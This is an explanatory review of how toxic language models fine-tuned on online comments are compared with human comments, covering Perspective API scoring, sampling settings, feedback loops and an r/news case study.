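# Toxicity in language models fine-tuned on online comments, and how their comments compare with human ones

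## Comment data, fine-tuning and how toxicity is scored

People fine-tune language models on comments from Reddit, 4chan, X and news sites to generate new comments. Given a news article or a post, these models write a reply in the style of the site. Online comments contain a lot of abuse, so a model that imitates them well should be abusive about as often as people are. Some researchers report that their models were about as toxic as the comments they learned from, but others report that theirs were more toxic, and others that theirs were less toxic.

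A model's *source* is the set of human comments it was fine-tuned on. The result is *reproduction* if the model's comments are about as toxic as the source on a stated measure, *amplification* if they are more toxic, and *attenuation* if they are less toxic. The measure has to be stated because two people can score the same comments, summarise the scores differently and reach opposite conclusions.

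### How people build a comment generator

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, give the standard formula. The probability of a text x with tokens s₁ to sₙ is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

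Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens people wrote become more probable. It treats an insult like any other word. If one reply in ten to a certain kind of post opens with an insult, the model fits the data best when it gives insulting openings a probability of about one in ten. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks unlikely tokens.

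The first round of training uses a very large, mixed collection of text and produces a *base model*. Developers usually then train this model on examples of good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers, to make an *instruction-tuned* model. This second stage usually also makes harmful output less likely. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), the base versions of two openly available models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, tended to answer offensive prompts with offensive text, and the toxicity probabilities of their replies sometimes passed 98%. The instruction-tuned versions still did this sometimes, but much less, with drops of over 30% in some cases.

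*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For a comment generator, each training example pairs a context with a human reply. Ahmed and colleagues gathered more than 556,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/news on 14,000 news articles, or about 40 per article. They fine-tuned a model on this material, then had it write 15 comments on each of 100 articles.

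The context can also be another comment. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 7,500 pairs of comments and replies from five political forums on Reddit to write counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge a toxic user or try to calm the discussion. They started with an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 2, which probably matters for toxicity because, unlike a base model, it had already been trained in a way that made abuse unlikely. A short round of fine-tuning on comments may not fully undo that training.

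### What a Perspective score means

Experiments like these produce more comments than a few researchers can rate by hand, so most researchers use an automatic classifier. For the past decade the usual choice has been the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to score new comments with it and compare them with older results.

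Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service gives each text a score from 0 to 1. According to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation hosted by ModsysML, a software project, three to ten people rate each comment in the training data, and the comment's label is the share of them who call it toxic. The classifier learns to predict that share for comments it has not seen. Another passage of the documentation, which a user quoted in a GitHub discussion, gives the example of "You are an idiot", which might score 0.8 because eight in ten people would find it toxic.

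A high score therefore means that many readers would probably object. Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025) point out in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* that the score does not measure how strongly they would object. They wanted to measure severity in posts about immigration, so they had a language model rate each post from 1 to 5 instead.

**Example: three removed comments**

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) prints a random sample of Reddit comments that moderators removed and Perspective scored as toxic. A five-word comment swearing at another user scored 0.93. A comment that called politicians stupid and then argued for promotion on merit scored 0.83. A much longer one, which mocked a user's Indian parents as losers and used a slur for disabled people, scored 0.86. The score estimates how widely readers would agree that a comment is rude. Nearly everyone would agree that the five-word comment is rude,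 though few would call it the worst of the three.

Researchers also disagree about whether the score is a probability. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) treat it as one in *RealToxicityPrompts* because Jigsaw calibrated the classifier, which means adjusting its raw output to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and that no real forum looks like that. If one comment in ten were toxic in a forum that otherwise matched Jigsaw's dataset, a score of 0.8 would correspond to a probability of about 0.31, because Bayes' rule turns odds of 4 to 1 under an even split into odds of 4 to 9 in that forum.

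The objection weakens comparisons less than it weakens single scores. If the same version of the classifier scores two sets of comments, the difference between their average scores is still informative, even though an average of 0.25 does not show that a quarter of the comments are toxic. That difference also reflects the classifier's errors and biases, and Perspective scores each comment without the post it answers.

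Besides toxicity, Perspective can score attributes such as insult, profanity, threat, identity attack (hateful comments about someone's identity) and severe toxicity, which is less sensitive to friendly swearing. The documentation of an R package for the service, *perspective package*, also lists experimental attributes that Jigsaw trained on the decisions of moderators at the New York Times. *Inflammatory* covers comments intended to provoke. *Likely to reject* estimates whether the newspaper's moderators would have rejected a comment, which they could do because it was spam or made no sense.

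One of these attributes can fall while others rise. In a separate experiment, Ahmed and colleagues compared two versions of a chat model and found that one was less likely to produce text that moderators would reject but scored higher on five attributes related to toxicity. Anyone who says a model's comments are "worse" than human ones therefore needs to specify the attribute.

### Other classifiers and a common test set

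Detoxify is a free, downloadable classifier from the company Unitary. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, its training data come from three public competitions organised by Jigsaw, which used comments from Wikipedia and a collection called Civil Comments. Up to ten people rated each comment. Detoxify therefore adopts Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and its scores, like Perspective's, estimate how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how severe it is.

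OpenAI's moderation endpoint is instead meant to help developers find harmful content in their applications. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, among them harassment, hate, violence, self-harm and advice on committing crimes. The endpoint returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category, plus one overall flag. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so score thresholds may need adjusting later.

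The endpoint has no toxicity score, so for a comparison on tweets, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) used the endpoint's highest category score instead. This had a correlation of 0.72 with Perspective's toxicity score, compared with 0.85 for Detoxify. The gap is roughly what one would expect, since Detoxify learned from Jigsaw's data and the highest category score can come from something other than rudeness. A comment that describes a bombing in detail might score high for violence without insulting anyone.

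RealToxicityPrompts is a set of 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues published to test how readily a model produces toxic text. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model continues the first half, usually 25 separate times, for up to 20 tokens each time. About 22,000 of the openings are themselves toxic by Perspective's score. The set is useful for comparing models but less useful for judging comment generators, because the openings are fragments of web pages and Gehman and colleagues deliberately included far more toxic sentences than the web normally contains.

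### Mean score, flag rate and expected maximum toxicity

Researchers summarise thousands of comment scores in one or two numbers. The *mean score* is the ordinary average. The *flag rate* is the share of comments whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among several texts that the model writes for the same prompt, averaged over all prompts.

The first two can disagree about which of two sets of comments is more toxic. Here is an invented case with ten comments on each side:

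| | Human comments | Model comments |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | nine at 0.20, one at 0.70 | eight at 0.05, two at 0.80 |
| Mean score | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Flag rate at 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| Flag rate at 0.75 | 0% | 20% |
| Highest score | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The model's comments have a lower mean toxicity score than the human ones, but they are flagged twice as often at a threshold of 0.5. This happens because the model is blander than people most of the time but offensive more often. Someone who wants to know the general tone of a discussion might prefer the mean, while the flag rate is more useful to a moderator, who has to deal with the worst comments one by one.

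The mean also depends on how the classifier spaces its scores. Correcting the table's scores for a forum where one comment in ten is toxic lowers the human mean to about 0.045 and the model's to about 0.066, so the model is now more toxic by the mean as well. The flag rates do not change as long as the threshold is corrected in the same way.

Flag rates are also hard to compare, because researchers choose different thresholds. Gehman and colleagues use 0.5. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), which has language models play the users of a social network, counts a comment as toxic if it scores above 0.6. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test of moderation tools on comments from German newspapers, reports that the recommended range for research with Perspective is 0.7 to 0.9. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces the number of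 human comments flagged from one to zero but doesn't change the model's flag rate.

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score expected among a given number of a model's texts, so it rises with the number of texts. When Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, write without a prompt, the expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. They also report *toxicity probability*, the chance that at least one of 25 texts scores 0.5 or more. This was 0.48 for GPT-2 with non-toxic prompts. If as few as 2.6% of texts scored 0.5 or more, that would be enough to produce this figure, because 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. Neither measure is comparable to the score of a single human reply. A fair comparison would use the highest score among 25 human replies to the same post.

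### What the model is compared with

Even with one classifier and one measure, "more toxic" can refer to three different comparisons.

Comparing a model's generated comments with the human comments in its training data shows whether the model reproduces, amplifies or reduces the toxicity of that data. Ahmed and colleagues made this comparison for their r/news generator and found that several characteristics of the generated comments closely matched the original data.

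Human replies to the same post provide a baseline for the model's comments. The choice of posts matters because some subjects attract more abuse than others.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows what the comment data did to it. Gehman and colleagues ran a version of this comparison when they trained GPT-2 further on toxic web documents. Its toxicity probability without a prompt rose from 0.33 to 0.93, while the same amount of training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 0.09. The training text had a large effect, but the rise to 0.93 does not show that the model amplified the toxicity of that text, because the documents were already toxic and the experiment did not measure them in the same way as the output.

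**Example: one model, three answers**

Suppose that 10% of comments in a forum exceed the toxicity threshold, but 25% of replies to posts about immigration do. Someone fine-tunes a model on the whole forum and tests it only on posts about immigration, where 18% of its comments exceed the threshold, up from 1% before fine-tuning. A headline could accurately describe the model as more toxic than the forum as a whole, less toxic than people replying to the same posts, or far more toxic than it was before fine-tuning.

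Cima and colleagues had 36 versions of their counterspeech system reply to the same 128 toxic comments and scored the replies with Perspective. Fine-tuning on the Reddit pairs was associated with higher toxicity scores than before fine-tuning. This result doesn't show whether the replies were more or less toxic than the Reddit comments in the training data. It also doesn't show how they compare with the human baseline for the task, which would be counterspeech that people wrote in answer to the same 128 comments.

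## What theory predicts and what comparisons with training text found

In theory, a model that learned its source perfectly would be exactly as toxic as the source. A person answers post x with comment y with probability p(y | x), and the model gives the same comment with probability q(y | x). Maximum-likelihood training chooses q to minimize the average of −log q(y | x) over the human comments. With unlimited data, the minimum is at q = p. Comments drawn from this q, with its probabilities unaltered, have the same mean toxicity score, flag rate and share of any particular slur as the human comments.

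If p and q match closely, they also match closely in toxicity. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of comments, such as the comments that score above 0.5. If the distance is 0.02 and people's flag rate is 10%, the model's flag rate must be between 8% and 12%.

Real models probably don't come that close, because a comment has dozens of tokens and the errors add up. But a model can get the wording wrong and still get the amount of toxicity right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. Suppose people write toxic replies to 10% of posts of a certain kind, and a model does so 15% of the time. Making every toxic reply to those posts a little less probable would improve the model's fit to the data. Training should produce corrections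 like this if they are easy to learn.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of the argument. They sort outputs into classes and show that a model's confidence in its most likely class is accurate exactly when no correction of this type would improve the fit. They assume that ordinary training leaves few easy corrections undone. A correction is easy if the model can predict, before the first token, how likely its answer is to fall into each class. The model writes one token at a time, so a correction to whole answers has to start with the first token. Toxicity probably meets this condition fairly well, since the rudeness of replies depends a lot on the subject of the post.

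Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on questions with known answers, in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones, but many instruction-tuned models were too confident. Of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and the one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences. Fine-tuning on comments normally works like fine-tuning on example answers, so the theory covers it, although the experiments didn't measure toxicity.

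A model can match a forum's overall flag rate and still get the rate wrong for particular subjects. For example, it might write toxic replies to 10% of posts about kittens and 10% of posts about elections, when people on the forum do so less often for kittens and more often for elections.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

The prediction also assumes a temperature of 1. A model gives each possible next token a raw score z, and the program that generates text divides these scores by the temperature T before it turns them into probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the formula:

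pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two options to the power 1/T. Suppose a toxic option has a probability of 5% and a polite one has 95%, so the odds are 1 to 19. At a temperature of 0.7, the odds become about 1 to 67, and the program picks the toxic option about 1.5% of the time. At 1.3, they become about 1 to 9.6, and it picks the toxic option about 9.4% of the time.

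It is tempting to conclude that a low temperature makes a model polite, but that depends on the other options:

| Options at temperature 1 | Toxic choice at 0.7 | Toxic choice at 1 | Toxic choice at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic 5%, one polite option at 95% | 1.5% | 5% | 9.4% |
| Toxic 5%, 95 polite options at 1% each | 9.5% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Toxic 80%, one polite option at 20% | 88% | 80% | 74% |

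A low temperature favours the most likely option, whether or not it is toxic. In the second row, the toxic option is still unlikely, but it is more likely than any single alternative, so lowering the temperature nearly doubles its share. In the third row, the post has already made abuse the most likely response.

Most programs also cut off unlikely tokens. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. *Top-p sampling*, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, top-p sampling removes the toxic option in the first row, because the polite option alone has a probability of 95%.

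Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, object that top-p sampling removes words people use. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p sampling at 0.95 always picks "Trump". In a comment generator, the same method could exclude a hostile reply that one person in 25 would have written, making the model's output milder than its source even if it had learned the source well.

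The two settings also interact, because programs often apply the temperature before the cut. In the first row, top-p at 0.9 blocks the toxic option until the temperature reaches about 1.34, when the option's probability jumps from zero to about 10%. Allen G. (2026) reports in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that, in a story written by Llama 3.1 8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens that top-p allowed from 4 to 51,845.

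Temperature's effect on a whole comment is harder to predict than its effect on a single choice. A comment gives the model dozens of chances to produce something rude, and one insult makes another more likely because it becomes part of the context. Because polite replies can be worded in thousands of ways, while a stock insult is short and always worded the same way, the insult could be the single most likely comment even in a forum where most comments are polite. Lowering the temperature won't necessarily produce that insult, since it acts on one token at a time and favours the most common opening words, which may begin a harmless comment. Finding out how a setting changes a generator's flag rate therefore requires generating comments with it and scoring them.

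Temperature may matter less for models trained on preferences. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories at temperatures from 0.2 to 1. Only the model fine-tuned on example answers changed appreciably. The similarity score for its stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose. Top-p had no consistent effect. If the same is true of comments, raising the temperature won't bring back much of the abuse that preference training removed.

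### Imperfect fit, earlier training and prompts

A model's output also differs from its training text because the model hasn't fully learned the patterns in that text. The training loss for each word is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that someone wrote. This loss grows without limit as q approaches zero, so a model has a lower loss if it gives every word at least a little probability. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one.

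The nearly uniform part can add toxicity, though probably not much. If one token in a hundred came from it, and one vocabulary entry in a hundred was offensive, about 0.4% of 40-token comments would gain a stray offensive word. Most other stray words would just make the comment odd.

Stray words do more damage in long texts, because each one becomes part of the context for what follows. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that generated text became more random as it went on. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the same in much newer base models, while human text stayed about equally predictable throughout. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text. At the rate of improvement Cao and colleagues use as an illustration, reducing this growth in randomness tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data.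 However, they studied texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and the error starts small, so it has little room to grow in a 40-token comment.

The effects of earlier training can also survive fine-tuning, in base models as well as instruction-tuned ones. If fine-tuning stops early, the model's comments will probably be between the source comments and the model's earlier output in toxicity. A base model trained mostly on mild web text would then write less toxic comments than the abusive forum it was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning on a polite forum could leave the model more toxic than the forum if the base model had been trained on harsher text.

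The prompt can change a model's toxicity more than any of these factors. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) tested Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model. Its toxicity probability over 25 samples was 15% without a prompt, 38% with non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 89% with toxic ones. Larger models generally matched the prompt's tone more closely, although their continuations were on average less toxic than the prompts. When Rae and colleagues opened with a made-up conversation and an instruction to be respectful and polite, toxicity no longer rose with model size.

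### Gopher and GPT-2 against their training text

Two older studies compared a model's output directly with its training text, and they reached opposite results.

Rae and colleagues generated 25,000 texts from Gopher without a prompt and scored their toxicity with Perspective. The mean score was 0.075, against 0.098 for the training text, and the median was 0.055, against 0.068. The share of texts scoring above 0.5 was 0.4%, against 0.8%, a difference well beyond the sampling error of about 0.04 percentage points for the generated texts. The output was therefore milder in general, not only at the extreme. They concluded that, without a prompt, the model did not amplify the toxicity of its training data.

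Xu, He and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 in *Leashing the Inner Demons*. They had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit. A sample of 5,000 texts from WebText, the model's training corpus, had a mean toxicity score of 0.133, and the stories scored higher under every sampling method the researchers tried.

| | Rae and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
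|---|---|---|
| Model | Gopher, 280 billion parameters | GPT-2 Large, 774 million parameters |
| Start of each text | No prompt | Story prompt |
| Sampling | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Several methods; top-k with k = 10 for the score below |
| Length limit for output | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Mean score of training text | 0.098 | 0.133 |
| Mean score of output | 0.075 | 0.216 |
| Difference | 23% lower | 62% higher |

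Xu and colleagues attributed the toxicity to the probabilities GPT-2 gives to tokens. They compared how often tokens occur in WebText with the average probability GPT-2 gives them. The correlation was 0.96, but GPT-2's distribution was flatter, so rare tokens, including toxic ones, would come up too often. Consistent with this, raising p did not affect toxicity until p reached 0.9, which they took as a sign that toxic tokens are in the last 10% of the distribution.

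Other work supports the general claim that base models spread probability too widely. *MixCE* (2023) had GPT-2 Large continue passages from WebText, WritingPrompts and Wikipedia, and on average the model gave human text a higher probability than its own samples, as one would expect if its distribution were flatter.

But a flat tail can't explain most of the gap in toxicity. With k = 10, the program can pick only from the ten most likely tokens, so the tail is gone. The mean score was still 0.216, compared with 0.206 at k = 20 and 0.209 at k = 40. If the tail were the main cause, cutting it off should have brought the score down close to 0.133.

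The prompts are a better explanation for why GPT-2's stories were more toxic than its training corpus, WebText, as a whole. WebText is a collection of web pages, while GPT-2 was writing fiction, and a story about "a god that hunts other gods" is more likely to contain threats and swearing than the average web page. To show that the model amplified the toxicity of fiction, Xu and colleagues would have needed to compare its stories with human stories written for the same prompts.

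**Example: what a matched comparison could show**

The published figures are consistent with GPT-2 either reproducing or amplifying the toxicity of the genre. If human stories for those 5,000 prompts had a mean score of 0.22, GPT-2's score of 0.216 would match them almost exactly, even though it is 62% higher than WebText's. If the human stories had a mean score of 0.15, GPT-2 would have amplified their toxicity.

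Gopher generated text without a prompt, which makes the comparison with its training text fairer, but it used top-p sampling at 0.9, which removes unlikely words that people do use. All six versions of the model, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, had mean toxicity scores between 0.072 and 0.079. Larger models fit their training text much better, so if poor fit were the main reason for the low scores, the largest version should have come closest to the training text's 0.098. It didn't, so the sampling method is a more likely cause. Rae and colleagues would have had to repeat the test without the top-p cutoff to confirm this.

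Length probably matters less. Xu and colleagues used the same limit of 200 tokens for the stories and for WebText, so length can't easily explain the gap between them. GPT-2's samples could be twice as long as Gopher's, which gave them more chance of drifting or containing an insult and makes the two models' output scores harder to compare. Gopher's comparison could be sensitive to length if the training passages were longer than the samples. The kind of text also matters. Perspective gave the highest scores in Gopher's training data to books and computer code, and Rae and colleagues thought the scores for code might reflect the classifier's uncertainty.

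The training data had a clear effect. When Rae and colleagues ran the same unprompted test on other models, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 42%, compared with 15% for Gopher. They also trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models, one on Gopher's data and one on C4, a web corpus whose makers had removed pages containing words from a blocklist. The model trained on Gopher's data had a toxicity probability of 19%, compared with 12% for the one trained on C4. A model can thus be less toxic than its own training text but more toxic than a model trained on cleaner text.

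Xu and colleagues also ran the same sampling methods on the 5,000 most toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts, and the pattern reversed. Keeping fewer tokens made the output slightly more toxic, with a mean score of 0.49 at k = 10 and 0.47 at k = 40. This is the case in the third row of the temperature table, where the opening is nasty enough that abusive words are the likely ones to follow.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 130,000 of these toxic continuations. The new model was very toxic even on ordinary story prompts, averaging 0.592 at temperature 1. Without the training set's overall mean, we can't tell whether the model amplified the toxicity of its training text. The top-k continuations for toxic prompts averaged only 0.47 to 0.49, but the training set also included output from other sampling methods, some of it more toxic.

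*ToxiGAN* (2026) describes a system that writes toxic examples for training classifiers. On four datasets, its texts were at least as toxic as the original data, while an earlier system, SentiGAN, often produced milder ones. Because ToxiGAN deliberately steers its output towards toxicity, its high scores do little to settle the disagreement about models that only imitate comments.

### Models trained on their own output

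If a model's comments appear on a forum and someone later scrapes that forum to train the next version, part of the new training data comes from the old model. A small difference between the model's comments and its training text might then grow with each version.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this happens. In each round, people add m new texts to the training data and the latest model adds k. The old data stay in. If nₜ is the total after round t, the distribution of the training data is

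Pₜ = (nₜ₋₁ / nₜ) Pₜ₋₁ + (m / nₜ) P₀ + (k / nₜ) Mₜ₋₁

where P₀ is human text and Mₜ₋₁ is the previous model's output. The first term is the old mixture, and the other two are the new human and model texts. A new model trains on the whole mixture, and the process repeats.

The result depends on what Taori and Hashimoto call consistent calibration. A training method has this property, with error δ, if its models' average toxicity stays within δ of that of their training data, whatever the mixture of responses in it. They prove that a model's toxicity can then never differ from that of the original human text by more than

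((m + k) / m) × δ

provided that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows. So the difference has a limit even after endless rounds, as long as people keep adding new text.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose every model is more toxic than its training data by exactly δ. Let h be the share of new texts that people write, p₀ the toxicity of human text, and x the toxicity of the mixture. The mixture stops getting more toxic when the new texts are, on average, as toxic as the mixture already is, which means x = h·p₀ + (1 − h)(x + δ). The model's toxicity is then x + δ = p₀ + δ/h, where 1/h = (m + k)/m.

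With a human flag rate of 10% and models that each add one percentage point, the loop would settle at 12% if people wrote half of the new comments, and at 15% if they wrote a fifth. If people stopped commenting, the formula gives no limit.

Sampling matters here because it keeps δ small. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, each picture in a set could show a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that samples labels in proportion keeps that share, while one that always picks the likelier label labels everyone a nurse and makes the next dataset more skewed. In one of their experiments with real pictures, women made up about 70% of the labels for certain activities. The first model predicted women 90% of the time, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds with 80% model-labelled data.

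For toxicity, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 small to complete the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. They started with 20,000 human examples and added 5,000 per round, of which the model wrote 4,000. In each round, they fine-tuned the original GPT-2 afresh. They counted a completion as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on Detoxify. They generated text with either top-p sampling (p = 0.9) or beam search, which keeps several partial sentences at a time and looks for the most likely whole sentence.

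About 23% of the dataset was toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's completions were. After 13 rounds, the rate was still 14.5% with top-p sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. Taori and Hashimoto call the beam search result downward amplification because they use "amplification" for any growing departure from the data, but in the terms used here it is attenuation.

This is a closer parallel to a comment generator than Gopher or GPT-2 writing stories, because the model had trained on human examples of the kind of text it had to generate. Its output was milder from the first round, before it had trained on any of its own text. Top-p sampling probably explains some of that, and GPT-2's earlier training on milder text may explain more.

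The model's toxicity rate stayed at about 14.5%, but the model came to match its training data more closely. By round 13 the training set had 85,000 texts, of which earlier models had written 52,000. If those were 14.5% toxic, the whole set was about 18% toxic, and the gap between the model and its training data had shrunk from 8.5 points to about 3. Taori and Hashimoto expected something like this, since a model with more data usually fits it better.

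The bound was of little use in this case. With an initial error of 8.5 points and four fifths of the new data coming from the model, it allows a difference of up to 42.5 points, so the toxicity rate could be anywhere from zero to 65.5%. It also assumes that the prompts never change, whereas on a real forum a hostile comment can draw more hostile replies and change what people write about.

Beam search had a much larger effect on repetition than on toxicity. Taori and Hashimoto used the number of quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. With beam search, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per completion, compared with a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 with top-p sampling. Beam search finds likely text, which is often repetitive. Whether that text is also less toxic depends on the prompt. Xu and colleagues found that beam search made GPT-2 more toxic when they used only the most toxic prompts.

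Newer experiments use text closer to online comments, but they measure other things. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on mixtures of human text and earlier models' output, including tweets and Reddit posts. In one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed over 20 generations when models wrote a sixteenth of the new data. The losses grew as that share rose, then levelled off once it reached about half. This fits Taori and Hashimoto's result that fresh human text keeps the loop stable, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) cites several other studies that support the same conclusion.

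The losses also varied by source. One of the two Reddit collections lost both quality and variety, while the other lost little of either, so a result from one forum may not apply to another, even on the same site.

The closest thing to a toxicity measure in Kovač and colleagues' work is an experiment on political tweets by US senators. A language model rated how far left or right each tweet was. Over the generations, extreme tweets on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common. But the average didn't always move towards the centre. Collections that started moderately left ended further left, and those that started moderately right ended on the left. If insults follow the same pattern as extreme political tweets, repeated training would make a comment generator milder, but senators' tweets are very different from anonymous comments.

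## Models fine-tuned on comments, scored against human comments

The most direct way to compare a comment generator's toxicity with people's is to fine-tune a model on a forum's comments, have it comment on posts it hasn't seen, and score its comments alongside human ones. Ahmed and colleagues did this for the Reddit forum r/news and found that human and generated comments had similar toxicity scores. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell models' replies from people's on X, Bluesky and Reddit. It usually could, and toxicity was one of the best clues. Both results can be true because two sets of comments can have the same average toxicity and still be easy to tell apart.

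### The r/news dataset

Every post on r/news is a link to a news article, so a top-level comment there responds to the article and not to anything the poster wrote. Ahmed and colleagues kept only top-level comments, all from 2023, and paired each one with text they extracted from the linked page. They then divided the pairs by date:

| Part of the dataset | Article and comment pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
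| Training | 333,850 | 60% |
| Validation | 111,536 | 20% |
| Test | 110,855 | 20% |

Because of the split by date, a model has to learn how people react to news in general to match the toxicity of the test comments. It can't do so by repeating memorized comments about the same stories.

The human comments in this dataset are probably milder than r/news as a whole. The dataset leaves out replies further down a thread, where people quarrel with each other, and moderators may have removed some comments before the archive copied them. A model that matches this dataset could therefore still be milder than the forum as a whole.

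### Writing keywords before the comment

Ahmed and colleagues wanted to generate comments on an article that differed in meaning, not just in wording. They fine-tuned one model in the ordinary way and another to write a few keywords before each comment, a method they call Intent Factored Generation. To get keywords for the training data, they had an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B summarise each human comment. For example, a comment asking what the cartel had to say about a story got the keywords "Cartel, Say".

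If i stands for the keywords, the probability that the keyword model writes comment y about article x is

q(y | x) = Σᵢ q(i | x) × q(y | x, i)

where the sum covers all the keywords that could lead to that comment. A model that had learned both parts perfectly would give every comment the same probability as people do. The keywords alone should therefore not change how toxic the comments are.

Temperature can change it, because the program can use one temperature for the keywords and another for the comment. Ahmed and colleagues used a higher temperature for the keywords, to vary what the comments were about, and a lower one for the comments, to keep the wording sensible.

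### How closely the scores matched

They scored human comments from the test set and both models' output on 14 Perspective attributes, which included toxicity, insult, threat, spam, incoherence, attacks on the article's author and attacks on other commenters. They report that both models' scores closely matched the human ones, which counts as reproduction in the terms used here.

The comparison covered the distribution of scores, which is more informative than the average alone. Two sets of comments with the same distribution have the same flag rate at any threshold, so comparing their mean scores and comparing their flag rates can't give different results. Ahmed and colleagues also plotted how strongly the attributes correlated with each other in both human and generated comments, for instance whether insulting comments tended to be profane.

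This is roughly what the theory predicts for a model that samples from its unaltered probabilities. Taori and Hashimoto, however, found that their GPT-2 model was milder than its training text. That model was much older and smaller than the r/news models, which started with more than 16 times as many examples. Taori and Hashimoto also used top-p sampling, whereas Ahmed and colleagues used plain sampling for their ordinary model. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

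Ahmed and colleagues show the scores for each attribute as plots, so it is hard to say how close the match was. Small differences would also be hard to detect with their sample of 1,500 generated comments, 15 per article. If 10% of the comments exceeded some threshold, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, assuming the comments were independent. But comments on the same article tend to resemble each other, and a correlation of just 0.05 between them would raise the margin to about 2 points. The experiment could therefore fail to detect a difference between a flag rate of 10% for people and 11% for a model, which is a tenth more flagged comments.

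The choice of articles adds some uncertainty too. The test set has over 110,000 comments on thousands of articles, but the generated comments cover only 100 articles. If the human scores come from the whole test set, the comparison could hide a real difference or create a false one should those 100 articles tend to attract unusually calm or angry comments.

### Temperature and variety

A match at one temperature also may not hold at another. Ahmed and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.3, and the first version of their paper, from June 2025, reported that the ordinary model became more profane as the temperature rose. Human comments don't depend on the temperature setting, so the ordinary model can't have matched their profanity equally well at every temperature.

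The rise in profanity makes sense if swear words are usually less likely than the polite alternatives. The keyword model's profanity did not rise in the same way, perhaps because only its keyword temperature went up. Raising it changes the comment's topic, but the wording still comes from the most likely words.

In the same version, Ahmed and colleagues described the keyword model as less prone to toxicity overall. They suggested that its greater variety might be the reason, and pointed to its much higher scores for "unsubstantial", Perspective's attribute for short or trivial comments. Short comments could well be less toxic simply because they have less room for an insult, although an insult can be as short as two words. In the current version, Ahmed and colleagues dropped the claim from the caption for these plots and noted instead that a coherent comment can still be toxic or profane.

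In one of their examples, where models generated comments on a story about Apple and text messages, a crude joke about Apple got a coherence score of 0.88, while a friendly comment praising iMessage and WhatsApp got 0.66.

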